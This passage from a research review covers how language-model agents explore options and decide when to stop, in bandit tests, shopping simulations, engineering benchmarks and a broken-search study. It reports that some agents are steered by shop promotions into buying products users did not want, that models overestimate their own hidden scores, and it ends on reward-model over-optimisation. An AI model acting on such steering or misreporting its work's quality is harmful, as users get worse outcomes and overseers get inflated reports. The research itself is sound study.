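Suppose an agent settles on the 80% arm in half its runs and on the 70% arm in the other half. It loses 0.05 successes per choice on average, the same as an agent that alternates between the two arms in every run. But the alternating agent keeps collecting evidence about both arms and could still improve, while the first agent will never improve in the runs where it settled on the 70% arm.

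Luck makes short runs even harder to compare. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main problem, the success rate over 100 choices typically varies from run to run by about 5 percentage points by chance alone, a quarter of the difference between always choosing the best arm and never choosing it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked at the choices themselves. A suffix failure is a run in which, from some point on, the agent never chooses the best arm again. They usually counted from the halfway point. The greedy fraction is the share of choices in which the agent picks an arm with the highest average so far. Here is an example run of ten choices with the three arms used earlier:

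| Choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Success | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The agent never chooses the 80% arm after the fourth choice, so this run is a suffix failure. Once the agent has tried every arm, six of its seven remaining choices (86%) are greedy. The exception is the fourth choice, when it tries the 80% arm a second time.

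Good algorithms also become greedy as they learn, so a high greedy fraction isn't a fault in itself. A suffix failure isn't always a fault either, since an agent with a target of 65% could reasonably stay on the 70% arm. An agent can avoid suffix failures by choosing every arm equally often forever, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues also checked for that.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of ten runs of 100 choices. The rate was 2% for UCB, which gives rarely tried arms a bonus, and 48% for an algorithm that always chose greedily. Yet GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's. In a longer test, with 20 runs of 500 choices, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs and earned substantially less reward than the standard algorithms.

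The only combination of model and prompt that explored well on the main problem was GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised record and written reasoning. Over 40 runs of 200 choices, it had a suffix failure in one run (3%). Replacing the summary with the full list of results raised this to five runs (12%), although the median reward was also higher. Two of the prompts that asked for probabilities avoided suffix failures, but the model kept choosing all five arms about equally often.

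Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not establish why the other setups failed. They gave GPT-3.5 records of 30 choices and looked at its next choice, but that choice depended heavily on where the record came from. Even the UCB algorithm chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time after random choices and only 9% of the time after its own, so a single choice is weak evidence of whether an agent explores too little.

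Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect whether a model keeps exploring. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told models to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm" with the highest chance of success or "by finding out which arm" had it. Models given the first version often committed early to a worse arm. With the second version, GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms on two arms whose success rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, but it struggled when they differed by 20.

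Others have tried to add exploration from outside the model. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which also reports suffix failures, uses a schedule that shifts from exploration to exploitation during the run. As with annealing, the schedule depends on the number of choices made, not on how good the results are.

### Training a model on bandit problems

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn to explore through practice. It trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on randomly generated five-armed bandit problems. The models saw how often each arm had been tried and its average reward, and reasoned before choosing.

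In supervised training, the model learned to copy 32,000 decisions made by UCB, including the written calculation of each arm's score. In reinforcement learning, it played 64 new problems at a time, for 50 choices each, under one of three reward designs:

- The original reward was whatever the chosen arm paid, including the noise.
- The strategic reward removed the noise by scoring each choice from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best, according to their true averages. The 70% arm in the three-arm example would score 0.67.
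- The algorithmic reward was 1 if the model chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results over 64 test runs of 300 choices each, six times as long as the training runs. Rewards in this test could be any number, including negative ones. The last column gives the number of runs in which the agent never chose the best arm from choice 150 on.

| Agent | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
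|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 4.7% |
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Supervised training | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6.2% |
| Original reward | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 4.7% |
| Strategic reward | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 6.2% |
| Algorithmic reward | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9.4% |

Every kind of training brought the model's average reward close to that of the standard algorithms, but it also introduced suffix failures. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, but it made poor use of what it learned. The model trained with the algorithmic reward chose the best arm most often and also had the most suffix failures of the trained models. It failed in only six runs (9.4%), compared with three for UCB, the algorithm it was trained to imitate, so the evidence that it is less reliable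 than UCB is weak. It is clearer that it had more suffix failures than the untrained model.

Training can favour this behaviour because a few bad runs have little effect on the average score. A model that quickly finds the best arm in most runs can outscore a more cautious one, even if it sometimes gets stuck on a worse arm. The training runs were also only 50 choices long, so they gave the model little exposure to how much reward a mistake loses over 300.

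The algorithmic reward has a further weakness. UCB itself makes greedy choices 83% of the time in the first 50 rounds, and more often later. A model can therefore match most of its teacher's choices by picking the highest average, without learning when to explore. Chen and colleagues found that the trained model usually described a formula close to UCB's but with an important change. The two scores are

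$$\text{UCB: } \bar{x}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}, \qquad \text{model: } \bar{x}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_a+1)}{N_a}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, 0.5 for the teacher, and the other symbols are the same as for UCB1. Like the visit-count bonuses used in video games, the model's version has no $\ln t$ term, so the agent can abandon an arm for good.

For example, suppose the better of two arms has an unlucky average of 0.1 after two tries, while the other has a steady average of 0.6. UCB returns to the better arm at about choice 35. Under the model's formula, the better arm's score stays at 0.47, so the agent never tries it again. A model trained on problems with rewards of 0 or 1 learned a bonus of $C/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $N_a$ is the number of times arm $a$ has been tried.

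Early in training, the model wrote the correct UCB formula but made arithmetic mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the later change happened because it was hard to work out which choices deserved credit, and the many greedy choices outweighed the rare exploratory ones. A model given supervised training only on rewards of 0 or 1 miscalculated when rewards were negative and then often ignored its own calculations. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve with the strategic reward but did learn with UCB as a teacher.

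### Choosing which agent to rely on

The options can also be other AI agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one that answered correctly 60% of the time and one that did so 50% of the time. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds.

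All three models tended to choose the better peer either almost every time or almost never. They committed within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse peer. UCB mostly chose the better one.

Some mistakes are unavoidable in only 50 rounds. If an agent gave each peer 25 questions, the better peer would still end up with the worse record about one time in five. But this can't justify committing to one peer after a handful of questions, when the evidence is much weaker. An agent that always uses the worse peer gets an average of five fewer correct answers over those rounds than one that always uses the better peer.

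Choi and colleagues also tested groups of agents that consulted one another on benchmark questions. Telling the agents to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing a peer at random. An external algorithm that gave uncertain peers a bonus worked better. A hint that helps a model choose among five buttons may therefore not be enough when its peers' answers also change over time.

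### When the names of the options carry information

Naming an arm "Highest Reward" may affect a language model's choices, though it has no effect on UCB. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how such names affect exploration. In the main test, three arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points, and the model made ten choices. Because the rewards were fixed, trying each arm once was enough to find the best.

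The experiment compared arms named with random strings of characters to arms whose names suggested a ranking. The suggestive names were either helpful or made misleading by swapping the names of the best and worst arms. The table gives the model's regret when recommending clothes, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model | Random names | Helpful ranking | Misleading ranking |
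|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Trying each arm once and then staying with the best gives a regret of 0.15, the same as UCB1. A model that follows a helpful name from the start avoids this regret. With misleading names, OLMo chose the 25-point arm every time in all ten runs, so it got no evidence that the other arms gave more points. It also explored very little with random names, so the names can't fully explain its behaviour.

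Gemini was much less affected by ranked names, but names drawn from everyday knowledge misled it. Its regret rose to 0.56 when the clothes that suited the weather gave the lowest reward. Austin and colleagues placed no limit on Gemini's reasoning but restricted the other two models to 150 tokens, which may account for some of the difference. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences between models or names are weak evidence.

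A warning about misleading names and an instruction to explore cut Qwen3's regret with the misleading ranking from 0.90 to 0.19. With the helpful ranking, the same text raised regret from 0.01 to 0.17, because the model used some of its choices to check information that was already correct. The right prompt therefore depends on whether the names are reliable, which a user may not know.

### Do newer models behave differently?

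Choi and colleagues found early commitment in both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same problem, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better explorer. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in searches where every result was exact and only the best one counted. In one task, the model searched a tree in which some branches looked good at first but led nowhere. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% of the best possible score, while a simple algorithm that chose partly at random reached 97%. Splitting a model's queries among several independent attempts improved its results, though the researchers proved that this could not help an ideal searcher on these tasks.

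Agents can also settle on a strategy too early in longer tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that the agent had settled too early on a poor strategy in 38 of them. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often the model settles early overall.

The most recent results vary widely between models. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory search among 160,000 candidate proteins, with 60 noisy measurements per run. On an artificial set of candidates, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements to retest candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. All five ended with a worse candidate than a simple rule that used 24% for retests.

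Retesting can be a form of exploration, because another noisy measurement may show that a candidate's promising result was luck. But too much retesting leaves no measurements for new candidates. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on the same data, and its final choice was at least comparable to the simple rule's. The models ran without tools and with reasoning off or minimal, so they might do better with tools and more reasoning.

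### Satisfied, or bad at judging uncertainty?

If models stop exploring because their results are good enough, better results should make them explore less. Austin and colleagues found something similar when they compared positive and negative rewards. They forced the model's first choice, controlled the reward and recorded whether the model then switched to another option. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative reward than after a positive one. In the clothing test with misleading rankings, subtracting 100 points from every option reduced OLMo's regret from 1.00 to 0.38, although the differences between the options stayed the same.

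This could reflect a target of zero, or an expectation that untried arms pay about zero. A model with that expectation would leave an arm that pays −25 and stay with one that pays 25, even if it were maximising reward. Austin and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which models compare rewards with the scale they learned to expect from their training text.

Models' written reasoning is also evidence against satisfaction as the explanation for limited exploration. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on choosing batches of experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet they preferred candidates similar to those already tested and avoided those a statistical model was most uncertain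 about. A stronger stated intention to explore didn't lead to rarer or more novel choices.

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models are inclined to explore but do it badly. The models' written reasoning may not reveal what determines their choices, but other results support this conclusion. Giving the models a tool that estimated uncertainty partly corrected the problem. Removing the record of past experiments also restored exploration, but this is weaker evidence, because a satisfied agent would start exploring again if it could no longer see its good results.

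Karim and Keon found that some models seem instead to have trouble thinking of new candidates that would work. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent at least half their measurements on retests even when every measurement was exact, so a retest could reveal nothing. Giving them a tidy summary of past measurements changed their retesting by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it in all three. The list should have made little difference if they had been satisfied with what they had. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It trusted single noisy measurements and failed to weigh their uncertainty.

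A more direct test of satisfaction would be to give a model a stated target, wait until it settles, and then raise the target.

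## When do agents stop working on a single task?

In recent tests that gave agents a single shopping or engineering task, most runs ended because the agent decided to stop, not because it ran out of time. Some agents stopped soon after finding something acceptable. Others stopped because they had too little time left for another change, or no way left to test one. Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep searching a source they have already judged useless.

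### Stopping on the first page of results

For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online shops in which an AI agent had to buy something for a user. Each request combined hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with comparative preferences, such as the cheapest one. Exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every preference. A product that met only the requirements was acceptable, but not what the user had asked for.

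Every task came in two versions. In the matched control, the shop promoted nothing. In the other version, it used eight common ways of steering customers:

- sponsored slots near the top of the results
- a default ranking that put promoted products first
- prices that left out part of the cost until later
- discount labels and reference prices
- preselected extras and bundles
- notices about low stock or high demand
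- badges and prominent ratings
- extra steps for anyone choosing something else

The products, prices and correct answer were the same in both versions, and everything the shop displayed was true. Li and colleagues picked the promoted products at random but never included the best one.

The first experiment covered five models on 52 tasks with about 70 products each. The models bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and in 17.3% of runs with steering. In most of the failed steered runs, they bought promoted products instead. They bought these products in 62.8% of all steered runs and almost never in control runs.

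Five further tasks used a much larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of the control runs. In the 50 runs with steering, it never bought the best product. It stopped on page 1 every time and bought a product that met the hard requirements. No run used all 250 of the allowed steps, so the agent chose when to stop.

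The agent seems to have stopped because of how the shop presented the acceptable products. This looks like satisficing, with the hard requirements as the target, but finding an acceptable product can't fully explain why it stopped. The first page of the control version probably contained acceptable products too. The best product wasn't on that page, yet the same model went on to find it in 45 of 50 runs.

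Another experiment supports this. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. When the product was in its normal place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. So the slot did much more than bring the product to the agents' attention.

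Agents that stopped early still compared products instead of taking the first acceptable one. In a test on the large catalogue, the request named two preferences without ranking them, and GPT-5.6 Sol never looked past the third page. In 45 of 50 runs, it bought the inspected product that was best on the first-named preference. When the preferences came in the opposite order, it did the same in 41 of 50 runs. The agent was optimizing over a very small set, which resembles the second of Simon's two adjustments, in which easy success narrows the alternatives the chooser considers.

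Stopping after one page can be sensible if the page is a random sample and a nearly best product is good enough. With 24 products to a page, the best product on a random page would beat about 96% of the catalogue on any one criterion, though the page would include the very best product only about 1% of the time. But a shop that controls the order can put any products on page 1, so the agent can't use what it has seen to judge what it is missing. Weitzman's stopping rule requires that judgment.

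The failed purchases were often poor ones. Li and colleagues scored each purchase from 0 for a product that only just met the requirements to 1 for the best. For example, if the budget is $1,000 and the cheapest suitable laptop costs $600, one that costs $800 achieves half the possible saving and scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$. In the 52 smaller tasks, steered agents that missed the best product averaged about 0.11. (A purchase that broke a requirement counted as 0, which lowers this average.)

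### Making the agent justify its decision to stop

Telling an agent to search more broadly helped only a little. Li and colleagues told agents to keep searching past the first acceptable product, stick to the user's stated priorities and check the product before buying. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 13% of runs on the large catalogue.

A program with two extra parts raised this to 80%. The first part had the model write down the requirements and preferences before it started browsing. The second was a check that the agent could call before buying. To pass it, the agent had to quote from the screen either the total number of results or the complete list of page numbers, and account for every product that might still be the best. The agent could not pass if a fact that could change the decision was missing.

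The check alone reached 67%, while the written specification alone reached 7%. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so 13% means two successes and 80% means twelve, but the gap is still too large to attribute to chance. Extra activity doesn't explain it well either, because agents took 1.9 times as many steps as before with the instructions and 2.3 times as many with the full program. The check probably helped because its questions covered products the agent hadn't looked at yet. Li and colleagues saw agents search more widely before calling the check.

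Agents can also settle too early when options are sent to them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first proposal, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

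If three equally promising businesses reply in random order, an agent that always takes the first proposal gets the best one a third of the time. Unlike Simon's house seller, an agent that can wait briefly and compare several proposals has no good reason to take the first one automatically.

### Hours of work without a pass mark

Many engineering tasks have no list of products to go through and no obvious end point. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 such tasks, including designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and forecasting storm surges. The paper is a preprint by researchers at Mercor, the company that made the benchmark.

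The agent had between 4 and 18 hours to improve on a starting solution. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology can achieve. There is no passing score. The agent could test its work on example cases, but the final score came from cases it never saw.

Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 runs in all. In 91% of these, the agent ended the run by making its final submission, and 59% ended with more than a tenth of the time left. The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, so agents usually stopped well short of the estimated ceiling, though some ceilings may be impossible to reach.

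Cole and colleagues also gave six of the models shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. The table shows how much of the time they used and how they scored.

| Model | Time used, 1/8 of full limit | Time used, full limit | Score, 1/8 of full limit | Score, half of full limit | Score, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 85% | 86% | 22.1% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 95% | 27.6% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
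| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 75% | 14.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 95% | 26.6% | 37.2% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 56% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 74% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 11.8% |

The two GPT models used nearly all the available time at every time limit. Claude Opus 5.5 used between 60% and 75% of it, whether the limit was a few minutes or many hours.

Opus's stopping point depended on the deadline, even though it rarely reached the deadline. It ended at 14.4% with an eighth of the time and at 41.6% with all of it, and left at least a quarter of the time unused in both cases. If it had stopped on reaching a fixed standard of about 14%, it would have stopped there with the full time too.

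### How a deadline works before it arrives

Cole and colleagues gave Opus the same tasks and tools and changed only the time limit. On aircraft design, runs with an eight-hour limit scored 14.3 points higher than runs with a four-hour limit (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7), yet 38 of the 48 runs with the longer limit finished within four hours. On storm-surge forecasting, the longer limit raised scores by 7.1 points, and 40 of those 48 runs finished within four hours.

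Opus also worked longer, so the gain didn't come from the number alone. With a four-hour limit on the aircraft task, it typically stopped after about 1.1 hours, while with an eight-hour limit it worked for about 2.5 hours on average. Ten of the runs with the eight-hour limit lasted more than four hours, so a four-hour limit would have cut them short. But most of the runs with the four-hour limit ended long before reaching it.

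Cole and colleagues read the records of 720 Opus runs on five tasks to find out why Opus stopped. On four of the tasks, Opus looked up its deadline in its first or second step and stopped when it had too little time left to make another change and test it fully. It left a smaller safety margin when the limit was shorter, so it used a similar share of short and long limits.

The aircraft task was different because it allowed only twelve test flights. Opus used all twelve in every run and then typically submitted its design within 15 to 20 minutes, often with hours to spare. It made its last test flight after 79 minutes when it had eight hours, and after 51 minutes when it had four.

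Opus stopped the first four tasks because of time, and the aircraft task because it had no way left to tell whether a change was an improvement. Neither reason is the same as being satisfied with the result. Without a way to tell whether a change helped, an agent can still make changes, but it can no longer learn much from them.

Opus could, however, have made better use of its flights. When Cole and colleagues gave it sixteen hours instead of eight, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart, kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one, and scored 10.8 points higher. There was evidently useful work to do between and after flights, and Opus also had plenty of time for it in the eight-hour runs. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the eight-hour runs took place three days earlier.

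GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and its scores were about the same. Like Opus, it stopped shortly after its twelfth flight.

One group of runs does look more like settling for a good result. In a task to compress a record of database changes, Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed that little was left to gain. It based this belief on tests that were too easy, since they didn't include larger, unfamiliar data. Programs for this task generally did much worse on the hidden cases than on the examples.

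### Was it right to stop?

Under Weitzman's rule, an agent should stop once further improvement is no longer worth the resources it takes. Improvements became smaller over time in two tasks with four-hour limits: designing concrete buildings and arranging the parts of a computer program. The score on the hidden cases rose by about 9 points in the second hour and 2 points in the fourth.

Cole and colleagues then had a new run spend one more hour on finished work from these two tasks. The average gain was half a point, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0, so the extra hour may have achieved nothing. The new run had no memory of how the earlier run had produced the work, so an agent that continued its own run might have done better.

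The benchmark did not penalize agents for using more time within the limit, so even half a point was worth pursuing. An hour of work costs about $10 in model charges for Opus and $5 for GPT-6.1 Sol, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Whether half a point justifies that expense depends on what the building or program is for.

Another hour can also make the result worse. Weitzman's searcher can always fall back on its best find, but an engineering agent can't see the hidden score and may replace a better version with a worse one. Of the 384 one-hour continuations, 92 ended below their starting score. In 80 of those, the score on the example cases had stayed the same or risen, so the agent had no warning.

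More careful testing on the same examples didn't solve this. Half of the continuations included an instruction to compare every change with the existing version and keep the original if nothing proved better. With this instruction, agents left the work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% without it, but their average score was no higher.

Some agents also kept working past their best design even without an extra hour. On the aircraft task, final designs scored an average of 0.047 lower than the best from the same run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all tasks, the average loss was less than 2 points. Agents were fairly good at choosing among their own versions, so the risk of submitting a worse one wouldn't by itself justify stopping very early.

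The models were much worse at judging how good their work was. When Cole and colleagues asked each model to forecast its hidden scores from a record of its run, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. An agent that had to reach 70% and overestimated its work by 21 points would stop at a true score of 49%, even if it was quite good at telling which of its two latest versions was better.

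Another way to use the time is to stop early and start again. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two independent half-length runs. In the second case, the agent submitted whichever run's version did better on the example cases. They repeated this comparison 48 times for each of two models, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol, on five tasks. The table shows the average results on a scale from 0 to 1.

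| Task | One full-length run | Better of two half-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to handle longer texts | 0.533 | 0.406 |
| Designing concrete buildings | 0.438 | 0.368 |
| Designing an aircraft | 0.630 | 0.568 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| Arranging the parts of a program | 0.644 | 0.643 |

On the benchmark's percentage scale, a full-length run scored an average of 5.7 points higher than the half-length run the agent picked from two. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length one, so picking from two recovered 4.0 points. If the agent had always picked the better run, it would still have finished 3.4 points behind.

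Restarting can save a lot of time on some problems, but it seems poorly suited to these tasks, because most of what an agent builds in the first half of a run remains useful in the second. But Cole and colleagues didn't test a larger number of shorter runs, or restarting only when the agent is stuck.

The loss from stopping early depended on how the agent stopped. Ending a run after three of four planned hours lost little on the two tasks with detailed measurements, but planning half as much work from the start lost nearly ten points on average. Opus often did something closer to planning less work, most clearly on the aircraft task, where it used its test flights in the first hour or so of an eight-hour limit.

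### Searching on after a source has failed

An agent can also continue when it has good reason to stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that required two facts from a small collection of texts. With each of its eight actions, the agent could search the collection, look up words in it or give an answer. In some runs the search tool failed and returned passages from the texts for other questions.

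After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether that result was useful. In runs where the tool never worked, the seven models called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered on at most 7% of questions.

Agents often had something worth submitting when they chose not to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results on each of 284 questions and chose to answer only one of those questions at that point. When the researchers made it answer from memory, it got 114 right, or 40%.

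Zhang and colleagues compared runs of equal length to find out what stopping depended on. Suppose an agent has seen four results. In one group of runs, it judged all four useless. In the other, it judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that leaves a source after repeated failures should stop and answer more often in the first group. If it answers in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, the difference is +0.30. An agent that stops after a fixed number of steps would have a difference of zero.

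For the four open models without help, the difference was between −0.11 and −0.02. More useless results did not make them more likely to stop. This does not fit well with the idea that they were weighing the evidence but had a high standard for giving up.

Telling the agents more about the task changed when they stopped, but mostly didn't change their reason for stopping. When Zhang and colleagues stated the limit of eight actions and showed a counter, the three smaller open models usually answered on their last action. Doubling the limit to sixteen moved most of their answers to the sixteenth action and didn't improve their success on a broken source. Showing an agent how many useless results it had received so far didn't make it use that number to decide when to stop.

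An enforced rule worked better. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the program running the agent removed every option except answering. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 across several patterns of failure and recovery. The threshold of five suited sources that recovered after at most three failures, but it could make an agent give up too soon on a source that takes longer to recover.

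Repeating a query to a source that has failed five times is hardly exploration, since there is little reason to expect anything new from it, but trying a different source would be. In another version of the test, the agent had a second search tool that worked, though the instructions described it as slower and more expensive. Two of the models switched after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action.

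Longer reasoning can make an agent stop too early instead of too late. When a source was permanently broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But with reasoning on, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions where the source was going to recover after two failures. The reasoning mode made the model quicker to stop but no better at judging when it should.

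The failures in this study were artificial, and most of the tests used fairly small models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. It still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

### Training a model to recognize the right moment

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, tried to teach this judgement directly. In their main example, a simulated doctor questions a patient, and the model decides after each answer whether to continue or stop. When it stops, a separate model gives a diagnosis based on the conversation so far. If it stops after $t$ questions, the value of the result is

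$$\gamma^t\, r(y_t),$$

where $r(y_t)$ is the reward for the diagnosis $y_t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes each extra question cost something. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1, the chance of one is 60% now, and another question would raise it to 65%. The question is worth asking if $\gamma$ is 0.95, because $0.95 \times 0.65$ is about 0.62. It isn't if $\gamma$ is 0.9, because the result is then 0.585.

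The obvious way to train the model is to show it conversations that stopped at a good point. But it might then learn to stop when a conversation is long, or when the last answer sounds confident. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical conversations:

1. They found a question whose answer sharply increased the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled the conversation "terminate" at that point.
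2. They replaced that last question and answer with another pair that left the chance below 30%, and labelled this version "continue".
3. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each decision, and trained the model on both the explanations and the decisions.

Both conversations in a pair contain the same number of questions, so the model can't use their length as a cue for what to do. It has to detect whether the conversation contains the necessary information. Zhang and colleagues addressed the same problem by comparing runs of equal length, but here the comparison is part of the training.

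Liu and colleagues also applied the method to mathematics problems, where continuing means reasoning for longer. They report that it improved both efficiency and success compared with other ways of fine-tuning the model. In one test, they compared the trained model with a simple rule that stops every conversation at the model's average stopping point. This check is useful because a model could otherwise seem to have better judgement just by asking more questions.

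In a variant trained with reinforcement learning, the model received +1 for stopping once the chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 50% or for continuing while it was lower, and −1 for doing the opposite. This reward makes 50% the target, so a model trained on it should stop at 55% even if one more question would raise the chance to 90%. Most patients would probably want a higher target. The training covers only when to stop, since another program chooses the questions.

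### More time or more alternatives?

Working time is a poor measure of how much an agent explores. In the engineering tests, the GPT models used more of their time than the Claude models but submitted fewer versions of their work. At half the full time limit, a typical run by GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol submitted five versions, compared with nine for Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. Fable still processed 211 million tokens per attempt at the full limit, more than twice as many as Astra.

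An agent that produces nine versions of an aircraft design might have adjusted the same wing nine times or tried nine different kinds of aircraft. Counting versions measures activity slightly better than counting hours does, but neither count shows whether the agent considered an alternative that could have changed the outcome.

Cole and colleagues tested one way to widen the range of ideas. They told Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work on the web before writing any code, and 79 of 80 runs did so. The runs with web access scored the same on average as runs with the same instruction but no web access. A review of the runs that used the web found 180 ideas that agents had taken from it and used in their final work. Of these, 132 also appeared in runs by the same model without web access. The models already knew many of the relevant methods and had more trouble making them work on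 the task than thinking of them.

Other researchers have kept the time equal and varied how agents search. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours on machine-learning competition tasks. Each agent session produced a complete solution, and one of four rules decided where the next session started:

- from the most recent solution
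- from the solution with the best score so far
- from a solution chosen by a version of UCB1, which also favours solutions that earlier sessions have rarely built on
- from nothing, with no information about earlier attempts

The first two rules favour refinement, while the last makes every attempt independent, yet the results differed very little. The largest gap was between UCB1 and starting from nothing, with UCB1 ahead by 2.7 percentile points (interval −1.4 to 6.6) in a ranking against human competitors.

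Starting from nothing doesn't guarantee variety, because the same model may choose the same method each time. The comparison therefore shows only that the rule for starting new attempts made little difference, not that variety didn't matter. The independent attempts did well early but improved more slowly later. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the attempts may have reached a point where some tasks needed refinement.

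Another test used a single session that lasted the whole 24 hours. Whenever the model ended its turn, a short message told it to continue, so it couldn't stop early. The model chose whether to refine a solution or try something new. This session won medals more often than any of the four rules, by a small but statistically significant margin. The model also had extra tools and remembered all its earlier attempts, so the gain may not come from making it continue.

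Forcing an agent to continue can lower its score. Cole and colleagues cite PaperBench, an earlier benchmark on which most models often finished early. Removing the option to stop raised the score of OpenAI's o1 but lowered that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one model that hadn't often finished early.

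## Is it better for an agent to settle for enough?

Settling early usually lowers an agent's score, but the result isn't always worse. The score is often a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. An agent that searches long enough for a high proxy reward may find options that score well without giving people what they want. This risk is a good reason to limit the search. It is a weaker reason to stop at a target score, because a limit on the amount of searching can serve the same purpose and is often easier to set.

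### How too much selection lowers quality

Companies train language models partly with reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a program relies too heavily on these predictions. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They treated the large model's score as the true quality of an answer and a smaller model's score as a proxy for it.

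In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ answers to a question and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. As $n$ increased, the proxy score kept rising, but true quality rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. True quality, measured from the average of the original model, closely followed

$$R = d(a - bd), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

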